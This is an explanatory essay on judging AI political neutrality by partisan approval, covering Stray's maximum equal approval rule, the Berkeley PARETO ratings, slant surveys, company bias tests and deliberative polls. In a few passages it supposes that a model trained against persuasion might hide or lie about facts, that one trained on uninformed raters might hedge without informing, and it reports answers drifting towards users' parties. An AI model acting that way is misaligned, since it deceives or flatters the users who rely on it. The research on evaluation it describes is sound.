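# Informed or uninformed partisan approval as the test of AI political neutrality

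## What does it mean to judge an AI's neutrality by partisan approval?

A politically neutral AI system does not favour some political viewpoints over others. Many people now ask chatbots about abortion, taxes and immigration, but there is no agreed way to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one. One proposal is for researchers to show an answer to people who disagree about the issue, ask whether they approve of it, and count it as neutral if approval is high and roughly equal on the opposing sides. A side is the group of people who hold one of the main opposing positions on an issue, as identified by their answer to a survey question. Partisan approval is the approval an answer receives from one side.

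*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which researchers asked several chatbots a question adapted from a Reddit post: "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" Suppose a chatbot replies with one paragraph about better pay for low earners and one about the jobs that small firms might cut. A supporter of the $15 minimum and an opponent both approve because the reply includes their own reasons. They then spend an hour with a balanced briefing on the research. The supporter discovers that the reply left out the evidence she now finds most convincing, and the opponent discovers that the paragraph on job losses relied on a forecast for a much larger increase. If a researcher asks them again, one or both may withdraw their approval, though a researcher who recorded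 only their first reactions would have called the reply neutral.

The two readers are invented, but their situation is common. One participant in the Berkeley study, who liked what Google's Gemini had written about the minimum wage, commented, "I didn't think of it that way before." That person was seeing an argument for the first time and rating, on the same screen, how well Gemini had presented it.

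### Why neutrality needs a definition

In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. In his research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that the order did not define the term. A few months before the order, he had published an article rejecting the two most obvious definitions: that a neutral AI persuades nobody, or that it is objective.

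Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, grants that persuasion is a real concern. He cites an experiment from early 2024, by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which political conversations with several language models made people of all leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train this effect away by running such conversations many times, measuring the shift in voting intention and adjusting the model until the shift was zero. But this training would treat every change of mind as an error, including one caused by a true and relevant fact. The model that scores best may then be one that hides such facts, argues against them or lies about them. Robotics has the same problem, because a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will also try to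 stop people from changing them. The shift towards Biden is therefore not by itself evidence of bias, since good arguments or omissions may have produced it, and measuring voting intention does not show which.

Objectivity also fails because a text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The writer may have left out a key fact, picked unrepresentative examples, or framed the material to favor one conclusion. The instruction to "just present the facts" does not specify which facts matter most or how to interpret them, and any rule for deciding this reflects a perspective. Stray also thinks developers could not get useful training data by asking people to rate answers for objectivity, because the raters would have no coherent notion of it to apply. Most of these ways of misleading work only on readers who do not know what is missing, which matters a good deal when readers are the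 ones judging neutrality.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, go further and deny that true neutrality is possible. Some of their arguments come from political philosophy. The ideal of neutrality already affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. Silence tends to favour whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Other arguments are technical. People with biases write the training data and give the feedback, and a model whose output varies at random could be neutral on average and still slanted in a given reply. The argument about the midpoint is much harder to answer than the one about biased data, which shows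 that neutrality is hard to reach but not that it is impossible. Fisher and colleagues themselves describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge.

Fisher and colleagues still draw a mild practical conclusion. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they accept that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they offer eight techniques for approximating it. Four of these apply to a single answer. A model can refuse the question, avoid it by saying something related, label its own bias, or present all the reasonable viewpoints, which Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism. All four have drawbacks. Refusal is fair to everyone but doesn't help the person who asked. Reasonable pluralism informs the reader, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, the answers grow long, and weak positions can look as credible as strong ones.

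A developer who adopts pluralism must also choose among countless ways to set two viewpoints side by side. Stray proposes a rule for making that choice.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray calls the rule maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side says so. Stray and colleagues later turned this into a formula. For a user's question *x* and a possible answer *y*, s1(*x*, *y*) is the answer's approval from one side and s2(*x*, *y*) is its approval from the other. Each score can be the percentage of people who approve or an average rating. The Berkeley study used ratings on a five-point scale, converted to numbers from 0 to 1.

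The next step discards every answer that some other answer beats outright. An answer drops out if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, P(*x*), and along it one side can gain only at the other's expense. From the frontier, the rule picks the answer with the smallest imbalance:

y* = the answer *y* in P(*x*) that minimises |s1(*x*, *y*) − s2(*x*, *y*)|

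Some made-up scores for four answers show why the order of the steps matters.

| Answer | s1 | s2 | On the frontier? | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, argues for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | 0.40 |
| B, presents both cases well | 0.66 | 0.64 | yes | 0.02 |
| C, presents both cases badly | 0.55 | 0.55 | no, B beats it on both scores | 0.00 |
| D, argues for side 2 | 0.45 | 0.78 | yes | 0.33 |

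Answer C is perfectly balanced, but B wins because both sides prefer it. Without the frontier, the rule would reward any answer that everyone dislikes equally, including a flat refusal.

In theory, the winning answer has no imbalance. The argument assumes that the frontier is continuous, which Stray and colleagues think plausible because a writer can make an essentially unlimited number of small changes to a text, each of which slightly changes approval. It also assumes that side 1 prefers some answers and side 2 prefers others, and strictly, some answers of each kind must lie on the frontier. As one moves along the frontier from the answers side 2 prefers to those side 1 prefers, s1 rises and s2 falls at each step, since otherwise one of the two answers would not be on the frontier. The difference s1 − s2 therefore rises continuously from below zero to above it and equals zero exactly once.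 That crossing is a pair of scores, which two quite different texts might share. If one side were so well disposed towards AI that it gave every good answer the higher score, the frontier would never reach the line s1 = s2, and the rule would select the least unequal answer available.

In practice, researchers know the scores only of the answers they have tested, so they work with an approximate frontier and may find no exact tie. They could also measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. All these methods pick the same answer if one on the frontier has s1 equal to s2, but they can pick different answers if none does.

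Even the answer with maximum equal approval may have low approval. Stray had a small language model answer the question "Is the current war in Gaza a genocide?" several times. One reply concluded that it was not, another suggested that it might be, and a third set out arguments for both positions. He expects the third to come closest to maximum equal approval, but thinks perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of even the best answer because of the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

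Stray bases the case for equality on the equal dignity of the people who hold the two positions, whether or not the positions are equally good. A side counts the same whether it is large or small, which helps minorities, but somebody must decide which positions should count as sides. Stray's test is roughly how many people hold a view, or how much is at stake, and he thinks a survey could handle perhaps three to five groups. For the minimum wage, the Berkeley study simply asked whether people support or oppose $15 an hour.

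### From Wikipedia's reader to the survey respondent

Stray describes his rule, maximum equal approval, as a quantitative form of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which tells editors to describe disputes without taking part in them. In the policy's original statement, Jimmy Wales, one of the encyclopedia's founders, wanted ideas presented so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". Stray's rule descends from this. But Wales allowed that some ideologues would accept only a forceful statement of their own view, and he aimed for writing "agreeable to essentially rational people who may differ on particular points". Philosophers would call this idealisation, which means replacing people's actual judgements with the ones they would make under better conditions. Stray made neutrality measurable by turning the policy into a survey, but he dropped the idealisation, because a survey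 records the judgements of whoever answers it.

Anyone who wants to inform raters before asking for their verdict will have to answer an objection that Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, makes to the site's present policy. That policy covers the significant views "published by reliable sources", but Sanger argues in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that people with different worldviews disagree sharply about which sources are reliable. He thinks a list of approved sources decides many disputes before anyone has described them.

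The question that raters answer has also changed. Stray's article said a survey should ask people whether an answer gives a fair account of their view alongside other views, not whether it is the answer they would have liked to get. He used "approval" only as shorthand for a yes to the first question, and his research proposal kept nearly the same wording. The 2026 study mainly reports agreement with a plainer statement, "I approve of this AI response". Raters also judged, as separate statements, whether the response was fair and whether it included their view. Stray and colleagues treat plain approval as a good stand-in for these judgments because the ratings correlate strongly and produce similar frontiers.

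That is reasonable evidence that the statements measure much the same thing among people who have just read an answer, but not that they would still do so once those people had learned more. Plain approval also leaves room for reactions that the original question was meant to exclude. One participant, for example, rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". A reader can also approve of a text simply because she likes it, but to judge whether it represents her view fairly, she needs to know how good the case for that view can be.

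### First reactions and informed judgement

Three kinds of approval could go into the formula. Raw approval is what a reader gives on first reading the answer, with no other information. Informed approval is what she gives after receiving balanced information about the issue or checking the answer. Deliberated approval is informed approval from a reader who has also discussed the issue with people who disagree. The supporter of the $15 minimum gave raw approval when she had just read the chatbot's reply, and an informed verdict after the briefing. To give a deliberated verdict, she would also have had to discuss the issue with the opponent and others like him.

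A rater can be informed in one sense but not in others. She may lack facts about the issue, such as how many workers earn less than $15 an hour. She may not know what the answer omits or gets wrong. Even someone who knows a fair amount about wages can miss an invented figure, and nothing in the text will show her what was left out. She may also never have heard the other side's reasons in a form its own members would recognise, in which case a weak version of them will seem fair to her. A fact sheet would help with the missing facts, but she would need to check the answer against sources to find its errors and omissions, and hear the other side's reasons from someone who holds them.

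Stray's defence of his rule relies on raters already having much of this knowledge. He argues that if people care about accuracy and completeness, the winning answer will tend to be rigorous, because a side that felt important evidence was missing would withhold its approval. Stray and colleagues also expect raters to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading ones for the other, which would push models towards factual answers, but they leave testing this to future work. This is quite believable of a committed campaigner, but much less so of someone who picked a side a minute earlier by ticking a box, since people can object to a missing argument only if they have heard of it. Restricting the rule to questions of value, as the Berkeley study did, does not remove the difficulty, because facts about what a policy does can lead people to change their values, as the study acknowledges.

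The definition of maximum equal approval requires a score from each side but does not specify what the raters must have read, checked or discussed. The same formula can therefore be applied to raw, informed or deliberated approval, and each yields a frontier and a most balanced answer on it. The Berkeley researchers collected raw approval by asking for ratings directly after a first reading.

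## How informed are the people whose approval is measured today?

Participants in the Berkeley study answered questions on four political issues, such as whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. For each issue, they chose between two positions before seeing a question about it from Reddit and an AI answer of about 150 words. They then agreed or disagreed with seven statements, five about the answer and two about the AI behind it, and wrote a comment of at least 60 characters. The consent form listed an expected time of about 12 minutes, which leaves about three minutes per issue.

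Participants received no briefing or sources and had no chance to talk to people on the other side. Nobody tested what they already knew, so the ratings of people who knew the issue well can't be separated from the rest. Even a person who had never thought about carbon taxes had to choose one of the two positions. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. The formula for maximum equal approval gives that person's rating the same weight as a campaigner's.

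### What the Berkeley raters liked

Stray and colleagues' dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues that divide Americans over values, from abortion to school vouchers, with ten questions on each. Nearly all of the 200 questions come from Reddit posts, and the researchers chose some that were neutral and others that were loaded towards one side. They collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. For the other three, they told GPT to argue for the policy, to argue against it, and to write a balanced answer by condensing those two arguments to equal length and adding a neutral opening and ending. In all, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of these 1,600 answers.

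The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a scale where 0.5 means neither agree nor disagree and 0.75 means agree. The last column shows the share of issues on which each kind of answer met the standard of maximum equal approval when compared with the other seven kinds.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
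| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Both sides rated the balanced answers well, although the average of 0.68 is a little short of plain agreement. Their ratings of Grok's default answers were just as even but lower, and those answers reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues. Liberals rated the other four models' default answers higher than conservatives did, with the widest gap for GPT. These averages hide a lot of variation between issues. On school vouchers, for instance, conservatives gave most models' default answers the higher ratings.

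Each side preferred the answer that argued its own position. Replacing that answer with the balanced one lowered approval by less than 10% on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to readers who objected to the answer including the other side at all.

The drop in agreement also depends on the statement that people are rating. When it was "This AI response is fair", the same move lowered agreement by an average of at most 2%. Some readers may dislike hearing the other side but admit that including it is fair. If so, a survey about fairness would be closer to what Stray originally proposed than a survey about approval. But people also found an answer arguing only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both, so they hardly marked it down for what it left out. Maximum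 equal approval does penalise such an answer, because the other side gives it low scores, but it doesn't penalise an omission that neither side knows about, whichever statement the researchers use.

Stray and colleagues report mainly approval because the two statements are strongly correlated. That correlation is compatible with this difference between "fair" and "approve". It shows that people who rate one statement highly tend to rate the other highly, which can be true even if average approval falls much further than average fairness when the answer changes.

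The participants' comments are the best evidence of what they were judging. The researchers used AI models to sort the comments of people who clearly liked an answer (37% of all cases) or clearly disliked it (8%). Among those who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful and neutral tone, 72% its clarity and 66% its balance. Only 13% mentioned accuracy and 3% evidence. A careful reader can judge tone, clarity and equal space from the text alone, but needs outside knowledge to judge accuracy.

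People who liked a one-sided answer praised its accuracy in 26% of cases, twice as often as people who liked a balanced answer, even though GPT had made the balanced answers by condensing the one-sided ones. The most likely explanation is that readers find claims more accurate when they agree with the conclusion. But the comments were short, and people who liked a balanced answer may have written about its balance instead.

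Complaints about balanced answers are harder to interpret. Only 4% of the people who read one clearly disliked it. Of those, 45% called it one-sided or unbalanced, although it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. This could be the hostile media effect, or some of them may have noticed that GPT had picked weak arguments for their side, which is what Stray hopes raters will notice. Few complained of omitted counterevidence (5%) or false claims (4%). The answers may have contained few errors, or the readers may have missed them, and the ratings don't show which.

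### Asking about slant instead

A year before PARETO, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a survey with more participants and a different question. They showed people anonymous answers from two models side by side and asked about partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, on 24 models and 30 topics.

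*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Users perceived the largest slant in OpenAI's models, four times what they perceived in Google's.

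One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that execution allows no second chance. Its answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and users rated it as left-leaning. The side-by-side format may have helped them, since a reader who had not thought of deterrence could find it in the other answer. PARETO's participants saw only one answer per issue, so they could not make this comparison. But a second AI answer is a poor substitute for a briefing, because both models may leave out the same thing.

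The researchers also tested instructing the models to be neutral. Users saw less slant in the resulting answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty also set out strong arguments for both sides, so some of the improvement may have been in substance. But a reader who knows little about an issue can recognise cautious wording much more easily than a fair selection of arguments, so a developer who trained a model on such readers' judgements could end up with one that hedges skilfully but doesn't inform people well.

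Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think users did not mistake plain facts for slant, for two reasons. Most of their topics involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them. The agreement across parties is good evidence against the idea that only Republicans were complaining. It is weaker evidence that users were not reacting to facts, because a true statement that liberals often repeat may sound left-leaning to members of both parties. Views on the death penalty may also depend partly on the factual question of whether executions deter murder. Hall told Harrison that answers users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thought users might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

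Low slant is also a different goal from high approval, since a refusal may show no slant and please nobody. Hall's own account, *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when evaluators had scored them as unslanted. PARETO's participants, by contrast, preferred answers that argued their own side. The surveys asked about different things, and the Berkeley researchers requested one-sided answers, whereas most of the slanted answers in Hall's earlier survey were written without such a request. Agreement may also affect what people call slanted. In Hall's data, Democrats saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did in the same models, so a reader who rates an answer as unslanted and excellent may partly be expressing agreement with it.

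### Asking whether an answer represents the reader

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans a question that demands less of the rater: "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" The goal of Overton pluralism is for a single answer to cover the whole Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as reasonable.

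Each participant took three of 60 questions, wrote a short statement of their own view, rated answers from eight models on a five-point scale, and then voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people who thought alike. On gun control they found six groups, including one that wanted stricter laws to reduce violence and a small one that wanted some regulation while affirming the right to bear arms. A model's answer covered a group's view if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4. On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the views on a question. Counting every view that at least one of the eight models covered raised the figure only to 69%.

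Fifteen of the questions came from Westwood's survey, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare the two measures for the seven models that appeared in both. Models that seemed less slanted tended to represent fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage. Seven models are far too few to establish such a link, because a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The suggested explanation, that a bland centrist answer can avoid seeming slanted by leaving out most of what people think, is still plausible.

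Participants needed to know almost nothing about gun policy to say whether an answer represented their view, because they know best what they think. However, that view was only what they could write in 75 to 300 characters before reading anything. An answer can perfectly represent a thin version of an opinion and still omit the best case for it. Participants did see other participants' reasons, in those participants' own words, but only after rating the answers to that question.

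Surveys on this scale are slow and expensive, and all three teams want AI to do some of the rating. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have already tried this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and some of their ratings, then having it predict their rating of another answer. The predicted scores ranked the models much as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated respondents and checking them against PARETO. Hall suggests surveying small groups of users from time to time and training AI on their responses. An AI rater trained to match people's first reactions will predict those reactions, even if its training data also includes detailed information about the issue.

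### Tests without lay raters

The AI companies test neutrality without asking the public. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposite political positions, such as one for an argument in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had helped both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence. On this measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

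OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings of each topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model scored each answer for bias from 0 to 1, checking for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering one legitimate view and omitting others. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

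An AI grader can draw on far more information about the minimum wage than a survey participant with only three minutes. It can detect that an answer omits an argument even when neither side would notice the omission, and Anthropic's grader can compare two answers that no ordinary user would see together. But an AI grader belongs to neither side and cannot approve on anyone's behalf. It applies the standard of balance set by its instructions and training.

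Graders also differ somewhat in what they count as even-handed. When Anthropic had other models regrade a sample, they agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% to 94% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that some of the models' disagreement arose because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked these pairs as failures. High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they could still all miss the same problems.

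Hall objects that companies should not grade their own work, and that AI graders' verdicts often differ from the public's. The first objection is good whichever standard one prefers. The second counts against the graders only if the public's first impressions are the right standard. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that people probably perceive more bias than the company's test finds (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). The test may miss things that the public sees, or people might see less bias if they knew the subject better. To find out, someone would have to inform a group of raters and see whether their verdicts moved towards the grader's.

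Another limit of relying on readers is that they cannot tell from the answers they get whether other people got different ones. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the November 2026 midterms, with and without the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Two AI judges, rather than the users, rated the slant of the answers. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift. To judge by PARETO, people would probably approve of such a shift, though each user sees only her own version.

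### Users in the federal rules

The US government's rules give users a narrower role than any of the surveys do. The executive order of July 2025 required models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes the central requirement of OMB's December 2025 guidance, that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and not bend their answers to suit an ideology. The guidance also forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This wording concerns the developer's intentions, so a model could satisfy it even if most people on one side disapproved of its answers.

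Agencies learn what users think through complaints. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask vendors for a feedback channel, which can be as simple as an email inbox, and must give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of model evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. Complaints can't be used to calculate an approval rate for either side, because they come from people annoyed enough to write and nobody counts the satisfied users. A complaint may come from a specialist who has spotted a real omission or from someone who dislikes hearing the other view.

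### The missing comparison

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to using informed judgement as a standard, though it tests persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. They compared the changes of opinion with those in four earlier Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample of people answered a survey before and after reading balanced material, questioning experts and discussing the issue in moderated groups. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the polls. This pattern did not appear in a control group that chatted with the AI about travel. Participants also rated how accurate and compelling the chatbot had been, but only once, after the conversation. The results therefore show how people's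 views of the policies changed, but not whether better-informed people would have judged the chatbot's answers differently.

None of the surveys of approval, slant or representation can show whether informing people would change their ratings, because none compared briefed and unbriefed raters on the same answers. PARETO's balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69 with people reading them for the first time. A briefing might leave both scores unchanged, or it might lower one and reveal an imbalance that neither side had noticed. The existing data could support one rough check. Poole-Dayan and colleagues showed each participant eight answers to the same question in random order, so some people rated a given answer first and others rated it after reading the other seven. If the two groups' ratings differ, reading more about an issue, even if only in other AI answers, changes whether people feel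 that an answer represents them.

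## How much do opinions change in deliberative polls?

Political scientists have often compared people's opinions before and after a briefing. Their main method is the Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. The results show how much a person's answers can change in a few days, but they can't show how anyone would rate a chatbot, since participants judge policy proposals and not texts.

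### From the first questionnaire to the second

The organisers begin with a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee of people with differing views checks it for balance. They then recruit a random sample of the public, stratified to resemble the population, and survey participants before they see the briefing. Participants read the briefing and meet, usually over a weekend. A moderator who gives no opinion takes each small group through the arguments on both sides. Each group then agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group sessions alternate with expert sessions until the agenda is finished. Everyone then answers the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

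Participants never vote by show of hands, and the groups don't have to agree on anything. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in the weekend, so the organisers can separate its effect from that of the news.

Many of these events now take place by video. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform that hosted dozens of them between 2018 and 2025. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), software manages the discussion and gives each person up to 45 seconds to speak before the next person in the queue.

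Fishkin claims that the second questionnaire shows what the whole public would think if it considered the issue under good conditions. This holds only if the participants resemble the people who stayed at home, and if they changed their minds because of the arguments rather than social pressure or a slanted briefing. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even then, the people who stayed at home may have no reason to defer to the result.

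### America in One Room

The best-documented American case is America in One Room, held over a weekend in Dallas in September 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report on 523 registered voters who completed the weekend and a control group of 844. The agenda covered immigration, the economy and taxes, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated 47 proposals before and after the event, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

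Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its members at the extreme. The table gives average ratings for eight of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
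|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.30 | 2.44 | 7.90 | 5.32 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Give every newborn a government bond ("baby bonds") | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
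| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 | 3.27 | 5.66 | 5.42 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share who wanted to rejoin the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%. Participants' opinions on capital gains and the estate tax stayed almost exactly the same. The control group's opinions hardly changed on any issue.

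The parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the result was significant compared with the control group. On some, both parties moved in the same direction. Democrats moved further from the Republicans' original position on refugees, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved more than twice as far the same way. Both parties also turned against baby bonds. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly. Of the 21 proposals that had been less divisive from the start, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

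Among people who had started at 0 or 10, both sides moderated on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would be expected even without deliberation, because people at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, and a few would move inwards if asked twice. But the control group also contained such people, and the shifts among participants were still significant when Fishkin and colleagues allowed for this effect.

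The minimum wage result matters most here because the Berkeley researchers sorted raters into sides by their support for the same policy. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59% over the weekend, while Republican opposition rose from 63% to 71%. Democrats had begun to worry about the cost of some of the economic proposals and about setting a single national wage despite local differences. If discussion can lower Democratic support by 23 points, briefing the raters would lead some of them to switch sides, as well as changing how each side scores an answer. Somebody would then have to decide whether to count the switchers' approval with the side they started on or the one they ended on.

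People's feelings about the other party also changed. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings moved by less than a point. These shifts make it harder to treat approval after deliberation as approval with better information. A reader who has spent three days with likeable opponents may object less to an answer that includes their case, even if she has learned nothing about the policy.

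It is also unclear how well these results carry over to the issues on which readers are least willing to hear the other side. In their review of earlier polls, Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberation can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as distinct from symbolic ones tied to people's identities. None of the 26 proposals concerned abortion, the issue on which conservatives in the Berkeley study marked down balanced answers most heavily.

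### Do the changes last?

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again during 2020. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after Dallas, participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they began, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

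Voting intentions, unlike policy views, differed widely between the two groups a year after the event. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among participants. Uneven dropout does not seem to be the reason. Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* page lists replies from 463 participants and 710 members of the control group, and the two groups differed in party and background about as much as they had at the start. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more confident that their opinions deserved a hearing. That would explain why people became more engaged, but it less obviously explains why one candidate gained so much after policy views had largely reverted. An effect this large from one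 weekend needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Changes in opinion were more durable in a later poll. In 2023, more than 500 voters discussed voting rights and electoral reform online, and the organisers surveyed them again about three months later. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform reports that support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions on their release rose from 50% to 65% after the discussions, then fell to 58% by the follow-up survey. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48%, then fell to 38%. Support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries, where voters list candidates in order of preference, rose from 44% to 53%, then fell to 49%.

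Roughly half of the initial change on these proposals lasted. The proportion is probably lower across the whole agenda, because the summary covers only proposals on which the lasting change was statistically significant. It is also much easier for a change to last three months than to last through ten months of a presidential campaign.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading does not undermine the method, because a public consultation needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh. They consider it natural for people to forget things afterwards and return to their usual news and friends. The same defence would work for a researcher measuring informed approval, since raters need to hold their views only long enough to record them. It is less help to a developer who wants people to keep finding a chatbot fair, because users will read most of its answers without any briefing, or long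 after forgetting one.

### Polls on how AI should behave

AI companies have used Deliberative Polls to ask the public about their products. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online over a weekend, on rules for chatbots, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results on 38 proposals. The table shows the percentage in favour of six of them in two of the countries.

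| Proposal | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users in every reply that they are talking to a bot | 34 | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 44 | 34 | 34 | 25 |
| Draw on views from the user's local organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 50 | 63 | 57 | 68 |
| Draw on views from the country where the chatbot was made | 45 | 58 | 41 | 51 |
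| Cite local media and national guidance even against the maker's values | 58 | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Use online activity to personalise replies, with permission | 68 | 71 | 59 | 58 |

Most of these shifts are smaller than the largest ones in Dallas, as one would expect on questions that no party had made contentious. After discussion, people cared more about consent and less about constant warnings, as the two rows about past conversations and reminders show.

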